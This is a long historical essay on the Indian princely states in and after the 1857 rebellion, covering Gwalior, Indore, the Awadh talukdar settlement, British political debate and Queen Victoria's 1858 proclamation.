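Jayaji Rao Sindhia, the Maharaja of Gwalior, was the most powerful of the Maratha princes. His state had two armies, the Gwalior Contingent of about 8,000 men under British officers and Sindhia's own troops. The contingent mutinied on 14 June 1857 and killed several of its officers. Sindhia's own soldiers sympathised with the mutineers, and leading men at his court begged him to join the rebellion. When he refused, some of them began to talk of replacing him.

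*Sir Hugh Rose and Gwaliar*, another chapter of the same Victorian history, considers why he refused. Neither Sindhia nor his chief minister, Dinkar Rao, liked the British, and both would have preferred an independent Gwalior. But British supremacy had given the state a security that earlier Sindhias never had. If the rebels won, the Mughal emperor, the Sikhs, Nana Sahib or Holkar of Indore might become supreme instead and leave Gwalior worse off. Major Charters Macpherson, the British agent, repeatedly made this argument to them in letters from the fort at Agra.

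The chapter calls Sindhia's loyalty "most weighty testimony" to the character of British rule. But in its account of his reasoning, he compared the British with the likely alternatives and judged that they would probably win, which seems less flattering to them. This reasoning is the chapter's reconstruction, although it fits what he did.

The mutinous contingent stayed mostly idle at Gwalior until October, while the British retook Delhi. Sindhia usually gets the credit for holding it there with pay and promises. The contingent then marched to join Tantia Topi, Nana Sahib's general, in an attack on Cawnpore, where the British had left only a small garrison. By the National Army Museum's account, Tantia Topi's army took the city at the end of November, before Sir Colin Campbell returned from Lucknow and defeated it on 6 December. A force maintained by a loyal prince's state had come close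 to cutting off the main British army in the north.

Sindhia faced the rebels in person six months later. Rose drove them out of Kalpi, on the Jumna, in late May 1858. Tantia Topi, Lakshmibai of Jhansi and Rao Sahib, Nana Sahib's nephew, now had British forces closing in from the east, south and west, and Gwalior to the north. They decided to seize Gwalior by winning over its army, and sent agents ahead to do so. *Sir Hugh Rose and Gwaliar* credits Lakshmibai with the idea, but only by elimination, on the grounds that two of the other leaders were incapable of it and Tantia Topi never claimed it in his memoirs.

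The rebels reached Morar, just outside the city, on the night of 30 May with an estimated 11,000 men and twelve guns. At daybreak on 1 June Sindhia marched out with about 8,000 men and eight guns. His artillery had barely opened fire when 2,000 rebel horsemen charged and captured it. All his soldiers except the bodyguard then joined the rebels or stood aside. Part of the bodyguard fought on until many of them were dead, and Sindhia fled to Agra with a few survivors.

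The rebels now had one of the strongest fortresses in India, together with Sindhia's treasury and arsenal. They proclaimed Nana Sahib Peshwa, his adoptive father's old title, and gave money to Sindhia's troops and their own. They also freed four Maratha chiefs whom Sindhia had imprisoned for rebellion and sent them to raise more men.

Rose had already given up his command because of illness when he heard the news on 4 June. He resumed command without waiting for permission. The monsoon was about to make the ground impassable for heavy guns, and he feared that Tantia Topi would use the delay to raise the Maratha districts further south, where there were few British troops. Marching in heat that reached 130 degrees Fahrenheit in the shade, he took Morar on 16 June. Lakshmibai died in a cavalry charge the next day. Rose captured the city on 19 June, and the following morning two lieutenants,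 a blacksmith and a small party of Bombay sepoys broke through the gates of the fortress and took it. Rose put the British loss in regaining the city at 87 killed and wounded. Sindhia returned to his throne.

Tantia Topi escaped and kept fighting in central India for months. But the rebels had held Gwalior for less than three weeks, and the wider Maratha rising that Rose feared did not happen.

### Holkar of Indore

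Tukoji Rao Holkar, the Maharaja of Indore, faced the same problem a year earlier. Durand had asked him for soldiers to help protect the Residency, and Holkar sent cavalry, three companies of infantry and half a battery of guns. On 1 July 1857 some of these men opened fire on the building they were supposed to guard. Durand sent a note to Mhow asking for artillery. The commander of the battery there reported its words, which *The Mutiny at Indore* (1926) reprints: "We are attacked by Holkar." After about two hours Durand abandoned the Residency and withdrew with the other Europeans. He later accused Holkar of treachery and declared that his dynasty had "ceased to reign".

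Bell's pamphlet is the fullest defence of Holkar. Bell, the former officer who had attacked Dalhousie fiercely, had been the paid assistant of John Dickinson, a wealthy man who campaigned on Holkar's behalf. His pamphlet answers a biography of Durand by Durand's son. The son described Holkar's troops pouring out of the city to join the attack, but Bell cites the officer who had commanded at the Residency, who mentioned no such reinforcements. The attackers appear to have included about 600 trained soldiers, only about 200 of them Holkar's and the rest from contingents under British officers. Durand's party, which included women and children, retreated at under three miles an hour, and nobody pursued it. Holkar had 1,400 cavalry, by the son's own figures, so he could have destroyed the party if he had wanted to.

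This is good evidence that Holkar did not order the attack, but it does not show that he tried to stop it. In 1870 Aitchison, the compiler of the treaties and by then Foreign Secretary to the Government of India, wrote in a confidential note that Holkar had taken no decided step until 5 July, when he sent a deputation to Mhow to express regret. Bell calls the charge "entirely false". A letter in *Indian Antiquary Vol 55* helps to explain the 5 July date. Captain Hungerford, the commander at Mhow, told Durand on 12 July that Holkar had been as helpless before his mutinous troops as the British had been before theirs, and had done everything in his power to help since the mutineers left Indore on the 4th.

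Holkar may have acted on 5 July because he had been waiting to see who would win, or because he had been powerless until the day before. The second explanation is more likely, since Hungerford was close to events and had no reason to flatter Holkar in a private letter to Holkar's accuser. That explanation does not show what Holkar would have done if the mutineers had stayed.

In January 1860 Canning refused Holkar any territory, saying that his conduct on the day of the attack did not command "either the respect or the gratitude" of the government. Bell blames Durand, who served for years in senior posts at Calcutta and could not clear Holkar without making his own retreat look unnecessary. That motive is plausible, though Canning may simply have believed Durand's report. Sindhia received a much warmer verdict because he had gone out to fight the rebels himself, but he did so in June 1858,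 after the British had retaken Delhi and Lucknow. When the Gwalior Contingent mutinied in June 1857, Sindhia had not marched against it either.

### Rewards

Stanley thought land would be the most welcome reward, and the British had plenty to give because they had confiscated it from rebels. They hanged the Nawab of Jhajjar, a small state near Delhi, and divided much of his territory among the Sikh princes. Patiala received a district worth 200,000 rupees a year, Jind land worth about 117,000 and Nabha land worth about 106,000. Aitchison records that the princes held these grants on condition of political and military service in any time of general danger. The ruler of Patiala later took more of Jhajjar's land to settle what the British government owed him.

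The smaller Sikh chiefs received smaller favours. Faridkot no longer had to supply ten horsemen, its ruler gained some honorary titles, and the British reduced the annual payments due from 23 minor estates by a total of 21,416 rupees. The Raja of Kapurthala, beyond the Sutlej, received two estates in Awadh. Such grants of rebels' land gave loyal princes a direct interest in the rebellion's defeat. The British had rewarded allies with Nabha's land in much the same way a decade before.

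Sindhia, the Nizam and Nepal also received territory. In the Nizam's case the British were returning Hyderabad's own land. In 1853 Dalhousie had made the previous Nizam hand over several districts, including the Raichur Doab and the rich cotton country of Berar, to pay for the Hyderabad Contingent. His successor now recovered the Raichur Doab but not Berar, and according to the Chamber of Princes he resented it. In 1861 the British also created the Star of India, an order of knighthood for princes and senior officials. The Maharaja of Patiala received it that November. Holkar received it too, and Durand complained that this had lowered its value.

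### Canning's breakwaters

Canning gave the best-known verdict on the princes in a dispatch to the Secretary of State on 30 April 1860 (Foreign Dispatch no. 43A). Metcalf (1961), in *The Influence of the Mutiny of 1857 on Land Policy in India*, quotes him as writing that the states had been "break-waters to the storm", which would otherwise have come over the British "in one great wave". Later writers made the phrase stronger. In the foreword to the Chamber of Princes' statement, the wave would have swept the British away "utterly and completely", a claim that does not appear in Metcalf's quotation. Canning was also arguing for a policy, since he proposed in the dispatch that the British should recognise the princes' adopted heirs.

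The Spectator's *The Golden Bull of India* (February 1861) set out the reasoning more fully. It held that without Gwalior the revolt would have spread from Cawnpore to Bombay, and that without the Nizam the British would have faced a Muslim rising across the whole south. It expected the princes to remain loyal once they felt safe, because the fear of annexation was the only thing they all had in common. The full argument was therefore that the princes' loyalty had limited the revolt, that they would behave in the same way in another crisis, and that secure thrones would make this more likely.

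Most princes stayed loyal in the sense that they did not fight the British. The exceptions were mostly minor rulers, such as the Nawabs of Jhajjar and Banda and the Rajas of Banpur and Shahgarh. But princes waiting for a clear winner would have behaved much the same way for the first few months. The British retook Delhi about four months after losing it, before many of these rulers had to commit themselves. If the siege had failed, some of the princes Stanley wanted to reward might have joined the other side. This is easy to imagine because Sindhia's reported calculations depended on a British victory.

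It is harder to say how far the princes' loyalty checked the revolt. At Gwalior, Indore and Bhopal, soldiers disobeyed rulers who stayed loyal or at least did not join the revolt. A prince's loyalty therefore did not keep his territory quiet, but he could deny the rebels his name, his treasury and his help in organising a campaign. This mattered at Gwalior in the summer of 1857, when a trained force of several thousand men stayed idle within reach of Agra while the British at Delhi were outnumbered. The force attacked Cawnpore only after Delhi had fallen, so the British could deal with the two threats separately, which is what Canning claimed, if he is read closely.

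*Sir Hugh Rose and Gwaliar* goes much further, arguing that if Sindhia had revolted in June 1857, the British would have had to abandon the siege of Delhi, both Agra and Lucknow would have fallen, and the Punjab would probably have risen. The claim about Delhi is credible, since the besiegers had few men to spare, but the rest is a chain of guesses. When the rebels took Gwalior in 1858, with its fortress, money and army, the Maratha country did not rise for them, but by then they were plainly losing, and they held the city for only nineteen days. A reigning Sindhia calling on the Marathas a year earlier would have had a far better chance of raising them.

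Even this limited test is not available for Hyderabad. A revolt there would have threatened the roads between Madras, Bombay and central India, and could have unsettled the sepoys of the Madras and Bombay armies, many of whom served near its borders. But those armies had their own reasons for staying mostly loyal, and their loyalty also helps to explain why the south was quiet, though the Spectator gave the Nizam all the credit.

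The Punjab is the most awkward case for the argument because it was a British province. *The Administration of India*, a history of the decade after the rebellion, points out that the Punjab stopped the revolt at its borders and supplied the men and material that took Delhi before help arrived from England. Many people at the time concluded that the Punjab's system of direct government was the best model for Awadh. A recently annexed province had done more to defeat the rebellion than any princely state. But its soldiers and supplies had to travel to Delhi along a road that Patiala's troops helped to protect. The British needed both the Punjab and Patiala, which supports keeping the Sikh states but not a general preference for princes over provinces.

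Bell made a different military case for the princes in *The Empire in India* (1864). He argued that an army's strength lies in the troops it is free to move, and that annexation turns a mobile column into a garrison because the prince no longer keeps order in his own territory. Bell thought that in an emergency the British could withdraw their troops from Mysore or Hyderabad with less anxiety than from any of their own provinces. The column stuck at Aurangabad in 1857 is evidence against him. So is Gwalior, where the British had to leave a regiment in the fortress and others at Morar after restoring Sindhia.

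Later commanders did not trust the princes' armies to stay loyal in another crisis. Robert Napier, who had chased the rebels from Gwalior in 1858, became Commander-in-Chief in 1870 as Lord Napier of Magdala. He warned London that the princes might be friendly but that their troops "can never be relied on not to join against us". He thought the small British force near Gwalior was safe only because the British held the fortress. In 1867 the government had already made Sindhia disperse the soldiers he had gathered at his capital, although he was within the numbers his treaty allowed. Canning had predicted that the states would be among Britain's "best mainstays" if a foreign enemy threatened India, but the officials who inherited his policy of keeping the princes watched their soldiers closely.

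The events of 1857 give little direct support to the claim that secure thrones would keep princes loyal. The princes had stayed loyal under Dalhousie's policy, when their thrones were least secure. The Spectator believed that fear of annexation united them, but it had not done so during the rebellion. A sceptic could argue that frightened princes had posed little danger to British rule.

Awadh provided a better argument for a guarantee. In April 1858 the Secret Committee of the Company's directors admitted that Awadh's kings had been "uniformly faithful" to their treaties and had more than once helped the British in difficulties. The British had annexed their kingdom anyway. After that, princes had no good reason to think that loyalty would save their states, and this might affect how they behaved in the next crisis. A guarantee could give them a reason, as long as the British kept the power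 to punish revolt, as Canning intended. It would not bind the princes' soldiers, who had their own grievances and had ignored their rulers' wishes at Gwalior.

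## Why British politicians turned to Indian aristocracies

The breakwater argument rested on what particular princes had done in 1857. Many British politicians concluded more broadly that hereditary leaders held Indian society together and that attempts to do without them had provoked the revolt. They applied this reasoning to great landholders as well as princes. The British first acted on it in Awadh, where they did not restore the king but gave most of the talukdars their estates back.

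### The case for doing without lords

For a generation before the rebellion, reformers had wanted as few people as possible between the government and the cultivator. Land revenue was the state's main income, and in each "settlement" officials decided who owned the land and how much they owed. James Mill, a utilitarian philosopher who became a senior official in the Company's London office, relied on David Ricardo's theory of rent, which defined rent as what better land yields beyond what the poorest land in use yields. On this theory, the state could take the rent without discouraging cultivation, and a landlord who merely collected it added nothing. Metcalf notes that evangelicals and free traders shared the utilitarians' confidence that Britain could transform Indian society completely.

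Some officials, including Sir Henry Lawrence, disagreed but had little lasting effect on policy. In the Punjab, Dalhousie backed Lawrence's younger brother John, who favoured the cultivators, over Henry, who wanted to preserve the nobles. In February 1856 Dalhousie's government ordered its officers in Awadh to settle with the "actual occupants of the Soil" and to exclude talukdars and other middlemen.

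### Disraeli's speech

Benjamin Disraeli, who led the Conservative opposition in the Commons, attacked this approach on 27 July 1857, eleven weeks after the outbreak at Meerut, in a three-hour speech printed in the parliamentary record, Hansard's *Commons Chamber*. Ministers were treating the rising as a military mutiny, but Disraeli argued that it was a national revolt. Until about 1848, he said, the British had governed by a principle of "respect for nationality", which meant keeping treaties and leaving laws, property and religion alone. He argued that India then had so many states, peoples and faiths that no combination of them could overwhelm the British. The princes' armies also gave restless young men a career, which is why an earlier official had called the states "safety valves".

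Disraeli thought the British had since abandoned this principle by destroying native authority, disturbing property and tampering with religion. He linked the first two by arguing that landowners, like princes, relied on adopted heirs, so the annexation of Satara alarmed every Hindu proprietor without a son. Officials were also demanding proof of title from people who held land free of revenue, which he estimated gained the government £500,000 a year in Bengal and £370,000 in Bombay. On religion, he blamed laws that let converts keep their inheritance and Hindu widows remarry. The annexation of Awadh then persuaded Muslim princes that they were in the same danger as Hindu ones, and turned the soldiers recruited there against the Company.

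Disraeli exaggerated in places, for instance by claiming that Dalhousie had abolished the law of adoption. He also described the princes as secretly united against the British. Robert Vernon Smith, the minister responsible for India, answered that there was no proof of such a conspiracy and that Gwalior and Patiala were already helping. Events mostly proved him right. But Vernon Smith partly agreed with Disraeli, conceding that Dalhousie might have gone too far over adoption and saying he had "not a doubt" that interference with Indian customs had contributed to the unrest. He defended the reforms as the result of pressure from Parliament and the public.

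Disraeli wanted a larger army sent to India, a royal commission to inquire into grievances, and a proclamation that the Queen would respect treaties, property, customs and religion. The Crown issued such a proclamation in November 1858.

### Conviction or experience?

Stubbings (2016) argues in *British Conservatism and the Indian Revolt* that Conservatives understood the rebellion through beliefs they already held about Britain. They revered locality and prescription, the principle that long possession creates a right. They defended the aristocracy, landed property and the established Church at home, and distrusted liberal plans to remake society. Protests from Company officials and Awadh's deposed royal family helped persuade them that westernisation and British exploitation had caused the revolt.

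Metcalf considers the rebellion itself decisive. He argues that the British changed course because the cultivators of Awadh, whom they had tried to win over, followed the talukdars into revolt.

If Conservative belief was decisive, Conservatives should have held these views before 1857, and liberals should have resisted them even after reading the same reports. If experience was decisive, officials of any party who had favoured the cultivators should have changed their minds after the rebellion.

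Disraeli's speech fits Stubbings's explanation better, since he gave it before London could know much about how Awadh's villagers would behave. Stubbings also traces Disraeli's outlook to his earlier works, including the novel *Tancred* (1847). But Vernon Smith could not remember Disraeli taking part in an Indian debate before the mutiny, and suggested that Disraeli was exploiting the government's difficulties. Disraeli probably held his convictions about Britain before he became interested in applying them to India.

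### The Awadh proclamation

Canning had a low opinion of the talukdars. He wrote in June 1858 that a few came from ancient families, but that most had been governors, tax collectors or revenue contractors under the kings and had acquired villages through forced or fraudulent sales. Mukherjee, by contrast, describes talukdars and their peasants as depending on each other, though the talukdars controlled a share of the produce, the wasteland and an armed following. The settlement of 1856-57 nearly halved the talukdars' holdings. Its officers wrongly assumed that landholding in Awadh worked as it did in the neighbouring British provinces, and they set the revenue far too high in many areas.

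On 3 March 1858, with Lucknow about to fall, Canning sent Sir James Outram, Chief Commissioner of Awadh, a proclamation to issue once the city was captured. A New Zealand newspaper reprinted the text that August in *India. The Revolt of Oude*, available on Papers Past. The proclamation let six named loyal landholders keep their estates and confiscated the ownership of all other land in the province, apart from any that similarly loyal holders might claim. Rebels who submitted at once would keep their lives and honour if they had not murdered any English people. For anything more they had to rely on the government's "justice and mercy".

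*Lord Canning's Oudh Proclamation*, a chapter of the Victorian history that also covers Gwalior, summarises Outram's letter of protest of 8 March. Outram believed that barely a dozen landholders had given the rebels no help, so the exceptions would mean little. He expected the rest to fight a guerrilla war that could kill thousands of Europeans. He thought the first settlement had treated them unjustly and that they had turned against the British only after British rule collapsed. He believed they would help to restore order if they could keep their land. In response, Canning added a promise of large "indulgence" to anyone who promptly helped to restore peace.

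By the time the proclamation reached London, Lord Derby's Conservatives had taken office and Lord Ellenborough had replaced Vernon Smith. Canning had written privately to Vernon Smith that a full explanation would follow, but Vernon Smith did not pass the letter on. On 19 April Ellenborough condemned the proclamation as "the disinheritance of a people", in the same Secret Committee despatch that acknowledged the loyalty of Awadh's kings. He wrote that Awadh's landholders were as attached to their ancestral soil as those of any country. Because the British had dethroned the last king on doubtful legal grounds and then taken land from the most influential families, he considered resistance in Awadh closer to "legitimate war" than to rebellion. He also objected that Canning had rewarded a few people and punished everyone else, when other conquerors had pardoned all but a few.

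The despatch is good evidence for Stubbings's argument because it invokes prescription throughout. But its author was an unlikely defender of Indian rights, because he had annexed Sind as Governor-General in 1843.

Ellenborough showed the despatch to John Bright, a radical MP, who asked about the proclamation in the Commons on 6 May (Hansard). The government laid the despatch before Parliament the next day. Canning's supporters protested that ministers were undermining a Governor-General during a war, and moved a censure motion warning that publication would encourage further resistance (Hansard). Ellenborough took sole responsibility and resigned, and the government survived. In a telegram of 12 May, now in the British Library, Derby told Canning that ministers disapproved of the publication but agreed with the despatch's policy, and that confiscation should be "the exception and not the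 rule".

The Spectator's *Lord Canning's Reply to Lord Ellenborough* gives long extracts from Canning's answer of 17 June. He agreed that Awadh's landholders deserved more leniency than other rebels, because they had been British subjects for little more than a year, through no choice of their own, and some had lost property unjustly. He had therefore ruled out death, transportation and imprisonment for those who had not committed murder. Confiscation was a familiar penalty in India, and the government could reverse it case by case.

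Canning denied that the revolt in Awadh had a national character, because its leaders were quarrelling among themselves. Mukherjee finds that the rebels were more coordinated than Canning acknowledged, and that their leaders were trying to build an administration in the Mughal emperor's name.

Canning and Ellenborough disagreed more about why the landholders (talukdars) should have the land than about who should have it. Ellenborough thought long possession gave them a claim that the British ought to respect. Canning thought they had forfeited their claim by rebelling and could recover their estates only as a gift from the government. Canning won the argument, and the talukdars got their estates back as a British grant.

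### New titles for old landholders

By October 1858 Canning had decided against the villagers. He wrote that the government had tried to restore their rights but they had shown no sign of supporting it, so they deserved "little consideration from us". The government settled the revenue mainly with the talukdars. Canning reported in April 1859 that only fourteen of them had lost all title to land.

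He later claimed that confiscation had been the only way to restore the talukdar system, because it cancelled every earlier title. This makes legal sense, but it may partly reflect hindsight. In his reply to Ellenborough, he had proposed using rebel talukdars' forfeited estates to reward loyal villages and individuals. He thought that abstract justice favoured the village communities and that only practical difficulties prevented a general return of their land.

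The government's orders of October 1859, printed in the appendices to *The Oudh Estates Act* of 1869, gave each talukdar who had agreed to pay the revenue a permanent, hereditary and transferable right of property, on condition of loyalty and good service. The government justified the system as "consonant with the feelings and traditions of the whole people". Under the Act, many estates passed whole to the eldest son, and Muslim talukdars gained the power to adopt heirs as Hindus did. Canning also made talukdars magistrates and revenue officers. Sir Charles Wood, the Liberal who became Secretary of State in 1859, approved, but warned against letting them judge cases in which they had a personal interest.

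These titles changed the talukdars' position as much as they restored it. The talukdars had to surrender their arms to recover their land, and the government now guaranteed their property. *Decadence of a Society* (Sheel, 1980), a review of Metcalf's later book on the landlords of northern India, summarises the result as a change from rulers of men to landlords living on rent.

### What happened to the people under them

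The orders of 1859 reserved the government's right to protect people with lesser claims to the land. Officials were to record what each under-proprietor owed his talukdar and fix that amount for the term of the settlement. According to a government statement in Hansard that July, village proprietors would receive a set share of each estate's net profits.

This protection was seriously flawed because the government promised to restore subordinate rights as they had existed in 1855, the last full year of the king's rule. By Canning's account, the talukdars had by then reduced the villagers' rights to "a mere shadow". Charles Wingfield, the Chief Commissioner from 1859, opposed recognising even these, and gave way only after John Lawrence became Viceroy in 1864. Ordinary tenants got even less protection. An Act of 1859 gave tenants in neighbouring provinces a right to stay on land they had cultivated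 for twelve years, but it never applied in Awadh, and the Rent Act of 1868 did not give Awadh's tenants that right either.

John Lawrence had governed the Punjab during the rebellion and remained the most important opponent of the new policy. When Canning extended it to the Punjab's sirdars, or nobles, Lawrence was on the Secretary of State's council in London. Wood reported that Lawrence thought very few sirdars could be trusted and objected to moving any village "from our mild superintendence to the grasp of a sirdar". The Punjab's record in 1857, under a system that gave its nobles little power, supported his view.

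Canning's evidence can also be read differently. The first settlement had lasted about a year, hardly long enough to earn anyone's loyalty. His complaint that not one villager had "dared" to support the government suggests fear more than preference. Metcalf thinks that villagers probably joined the talukdars out of loyalty to their king, or because the talukdars' armed men left them little choice. Mukherjee shows that the settlement had overtaxed some villagers, who therefore had no benefit to be grateful for. The talukdars had rebelled too, including some whose revenue the British had lowered, so ingratitude cannot explain why only the villagers lost favour. The better explanation is that talukdars could bring thousands of people into a revolt or out of it, and Mukherjee's account of mutual dependence supports Canning on that point.

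The settlement in Awadh supports Metcalf's argument better than Stubbings's. Canning was not a Conservative. He had served in Palmerston's cabinet, and his government carried out most of the pro-cultivator settlement before he reversed it. Wood, another Liberal, supported the reversal. Metcalf links the change to a newer kind of liberalism, represented by the writer Walter Bagehot, that valued deference and accepted a class structure as long as individuals could rise within it. But experience of the rebellion does not fully explain the change, because Lawrence lived through it too and kept his opinion. The Punjab's cultivators had also given Canning no similar reason to turn to its nobles. Metcalf's argument would be weaker if letters from before May 1857 showed that Canning or Wood already doubted the village settlement. Stubbings is more convincing on the language of Derby's government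 and its promise to respect Indian institutions.

### Maine and Lytton

In the 1860s and 1870s Sir Henry Maine provided a theoretical basis for this caution. Maine, the legal member of the Viceroy's council from 1862 to 1869, had argued in *Ancient Law* (1861) that progressive societies move from status, where people's rights depend on the family or group they are born into, to contract, where rights depend on agreements they make as individuals. He placed much of India near the earlier stage and warned that British courts were dissolving its customs. Officials could conclude that reform would break up the old order before anything had replaced it. But Maine was most interested in the village community, so his work supported the case for Lawrence's cultivators at least as well as the case for the talukdars.

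Lord Lytton, whom Disraeli sent out as Viceroy in 1876, had no such interest in the village. That May he wrote to Lord Salisbury, the Secretary of State, who had earlier defended Indian rule in the dispute over Mysore. He argued that Britain could not hold India just by governing the peasants well. He considered them politically inert and thought that if they ever acted, they would follow their own chiefs and princes, even oppressive ones. Canning had reached much the same conclusion about one province after a war, and Lytton applied it to the whole country in peacetime. He proposed a consultative council of princes and senior British officials under the Viceroy. Stubbings notes that the plan failed and that only an honorary title, "councillors of the empress", survived.

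## The Queen's proclamation of 1858

Disraeli called for a royal proclamation in July 1857, while in opposition. He raised the idea with Queen Victoria in June 1858, when he was Chancellor of the Exchequer and the bill to end the Company's rule was going through the Commons. In a letter in her published correspondence (Project Gutenberg), he called the bill "only the antechamber of an imperial palace". He wanted proclamations, courts of appeal and ceremonies to impress her name on Indian life. John Bright was more specific, asking for a proclamation that offered an amnesty and religious toleration, and upheld property titles and adopted heirs, according to *Empress*, Taylor's (2018) study of Victoria and India. The Queen's proclamation covered all of these except adopted heirs.

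### Who wrote it

Lord Derby and his ministers began drafting as soon as the Act passed in August 1858. Religion gave them the most trouble, because the Queen's title "Defender of the Faith" was hard to reconcile with a promise not to spread any faith. One minister complained that the draft made her look indifferent to religious truth. Derby's son Lord Stanley, now Secretary of State for India, then told a deputation of missionaries that the government would not favour European opinions over Indian ones. Disraeli warned him that no government could survive if people thought it slighted religion at home.

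The Queen was visiting Prussia with her husband, Prince Albert, when the Foreign Secretary, Lord Malmesbury, showed her the draft. According to Taylor, she told him that it "must be almost entirely remodelled". She wanted to speak as "We" wherever the draft referred to the British government. She also wanted to ground toleration in her own attachment to Christianity, promise general prosperity as well as relief of poverty, and guarantee ancient laws and usages. Malmesbury agreed about the tone and told Derby that the draft read like "a respectable magistrate's notice".

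On 15 August the Queen asked Derby to write the proclamation himself and to remember that "a female Sovereign" was addressing more than 100 million people after a bloody civil war. She wanted him to point out the privileges Indians would gain by "being placed on an equality with the subjects of the British Crown".

Accounts differ on how Derby responded. *The Trial of the King of Dehli, and the Queen's Proclamation*, a chapter of the Victorian history that covers Gwalior, says he recast the draft after a warning telegram from Malmesbury, before the Queen's letter arrived. It claims that the new version met every objection. Taylor finds that Derby told the Queen he could not compare the draft with her comments because it had already gone to the printers, but that he had avoided everything she disliked. In both accounts, Derby made his changes without her written objections in front of him.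 He may have made more later, since on 4 September she was still asking for a copy "whenever the Proclamation is finally printed".

Victoria got the royal "We" and the passage on religion, which she told Canning she had "strongly insisted on", but she did not get equality. In the final text she accepted "the same obligations of Duty" towards Indians as towards her other subjects, which did not commit her to giving them the same rights. The Victorian chapter's claim that Derby met every objection is therefore wrong.

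None of the objections that Taylor reports concerned the princes, so the clauses about them probably came from Derby's ministers. Sir George Clerk is a possible source, because he had defended the Satara adoption as Governor of Bombay and was now the senior official under Stanley. However, Taylor mentions him only in a discussion of how to translate "Defender of the Faith".

### Publication

Canning received the text on 17 October and published it at Allahabad on 1 November. Officials read it aloud that day in the main towns and army stations of British India and in the princely states. Some had received their copies only five days earlier. In Madras nobody had time to advertise the ceremony, so only the troops attended. Translators struggled to find a Hindustani title for a reigning queen.

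The government worked hard to spread the text, sending a copy to every village in the Punjab. An official collection of the translations, catalogued by the Wellcome Collection, includes Burmese, Karen and Malay as well as the main Indian languages. *Vol 261 Squadron and Miscellaneous*, a file in the Qatar Digital Library, preserves Persian and Arabic versions that the British Resident in the Persian Gulf circulated. The ruler of Muscat told the Resident that the town had been illuminated for three nights.

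### The clauses on the princes

The Queen began her message to the princes by accepting all "Treaties and Engagements" made with them by the Company or under its authority, and promised that these would be "scrupulously maintained". The word "engagements" mattered because most states had no treaty. Aitchison, who joined the government's foreign department in 1859, thought the proclamation was important mainly for this promise. The full text of the proclamation is in Milestone Documents' *Queen Victoria*.

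The Queen also expected "the like observance" of the treaties from the princes. They had to keep paying subsidies, stay out of foreign relations and fulfil the duty of "subordinate co-operation". Her promise to keep the treaties still left the British free to decide what the treaties meant. It would not have prevented the annexation of Satara, because Dalhousie had claimed to be interpreting that state's treaty, not breaking it.

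She then declared, "We desire no extension of Our present territorial Possessions". This expressed a wish and was worded more weakly than the pledges around it. She would permit no attack on her own dominions or rights, and she promised that she "shall sanction no encroachment" on those of others.

Under Dalhousie's theory, the British encroached on nobody when a state lapsed, because no lawful heir existed to lose it. An official who accepted that theory could annex the state without breaking the pledge against encroachment. Lapse was harder to reconcile with the Queen's statement that she desired no extension of British territory, since any annexation would add to it. That statement was the princes' best protection against lapse, but it expressed only a wish, and it did not prevent the conquest of Upper Burma in the 1880s. Because it referred to "present" territory, it also let the British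 keep everything Dalhousie had annexed.

Finally, the Queen promised to respect the princes' "Rights, Dignity, and Honour" as her own, but she did not list the rights. The mention of dignity must have been welcome to rulers who remembered the auction of the Nagpur family's jewels and elephants. In the same sentence, she wished the princes and "Our own Subjects" the prosperity that came only from "internal Peace and good Government". Because this wording named the princes separately from her subjects, a prince could argue that he was not one of them, but a Resident could equally argue that it made good government in the states a British concern. The British had already annexed Awadh for bad government.

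The other main clauses dealt with British India. The Queen ordered her officials not to interfere with anyone's religion and promised all faiths equal protection under the law. She opened government service to qualified subjects of every race and creed, "so far as may be". She pardoned rebels who went home before 1 January 1859, except those convicted of taking part in the murder of British subjects. For rebel leaders and people who had knowingly sheltered murderers, she promised only to spare their lives. She promised to protect people's rights in inherited land, subject to the state's "equitable demands".

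The people of the princely states gained much less. The Queen addressed the proclamation to the "Princes, Chiefs, and People of India", but she accepted a duty only towards the "Natives of Our Indian Territories". She promised to respect the honour of princes such as the Nizam of Hyderabad, but made no promise about how they should treat their subjects.

### What the Queen left out

The proclamation did not mention adoption, so the directors' ruling on Satara still stood. Many princes nevertheless believed that the Queen had withdrawn it. *The Trial of the King of Dehli* reports that princes and landowners thought the proclamation made their right to adopt "absolutely inviolate". Taylor also thinks the proclamation implied acceptance of that right. This is a fair inference from the sentence about extension, but a childless prince could not be sure. The government could have removed the doubt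 by adopting Bright's wording. Instead, Canning had to remove it later through sanads to individual rulers.

The Queen also returned none of the annexed states and set no limit on British intervention inside the remaining ones. She did not say when a Resident could overrule a minister, or what degree of misrule would justify removing a ruler. She named no court or arbitrator to hear a prince's complaint against the government, so he had to take it to the government itself.

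### Its legal force

The Government of India Act of August 1858 had already made the Company's treaties binding on the Queen. The proclamation was an act of the Crown on the advice of ministers, and the Crown could not override a statute. Its promise to maintain the treaties therefore added little in law to the Act. Its sentences on territory and honour went further than the Act, but no statute backed them.

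Even the Act did not give the princes a practical remedy. In 1859 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for India, heard a claim by a widow of the last Raja of Tanjore to recover private property that the Company had seized when it ended the family's title. The judges decided that the seizure was an act of state, a dealing between sovereign powers, and that ordinary courts could not review it. A prince who accused the British of breaking a treaty would have met the same obstacle.

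People in British India could at least go to court, but the proclamation did not help them much there. In 1870 a barrister cited it in the Calcutta High Court on behalf of two Muslims whom the government was holding without trial. The court upheld the Viceroy's power to detain them. In 1882, in *Empress v. Tegha Singh*, the same court ruled that Acts of the Indian legislature took precedence over the proclamation.

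The courts refused to treat the proclamation as a source of Indians' rights, but officials relied on it as a source of Indians' duties. Taylor notes that the Penal Code, in force from 1862, had a new section on offences against the state, which cited the proclamation to define the allegiance that Indians owed the Queen. He finds no other mention of it in the legal codes of the period.

### The Begum's reply

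Begum Hazrat Mahal, a wife of the deposed king of Awadh, soon issued a proclamation in reply, challenging the Queen's promises one by one. She had stayed in Lucknow when the king left in 1856, and the rebels had put her young son, Birjis Qadr, on the throne in the summer of 1857. She had since lost the city but was still fighting. The National Archives of India holds a translation of her proclamation.

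The Begum argued that little had changed, because the Company's laws, officials and Governor-General were all still in place. The Queen had accepted the Company's treaties, but this did not reassure the Begum, because the Company had seized Awadh despite its treaties. She asked why the Queen, if she wanted no more territory, did not give Awadh back when its people wanted their own ruler.

She also doubted the promise of toleration from a Queen who declared Christianity true, and replied that the true religion had one God, not three. The Leader, a London weekly, mocked her theology in January 1859 and took her reply as evidence that the amnesty was winning people over. That was probably right, since she had little reason to answer an offer her followers were ignoring. But the paper did not address what she had said about Awadh.

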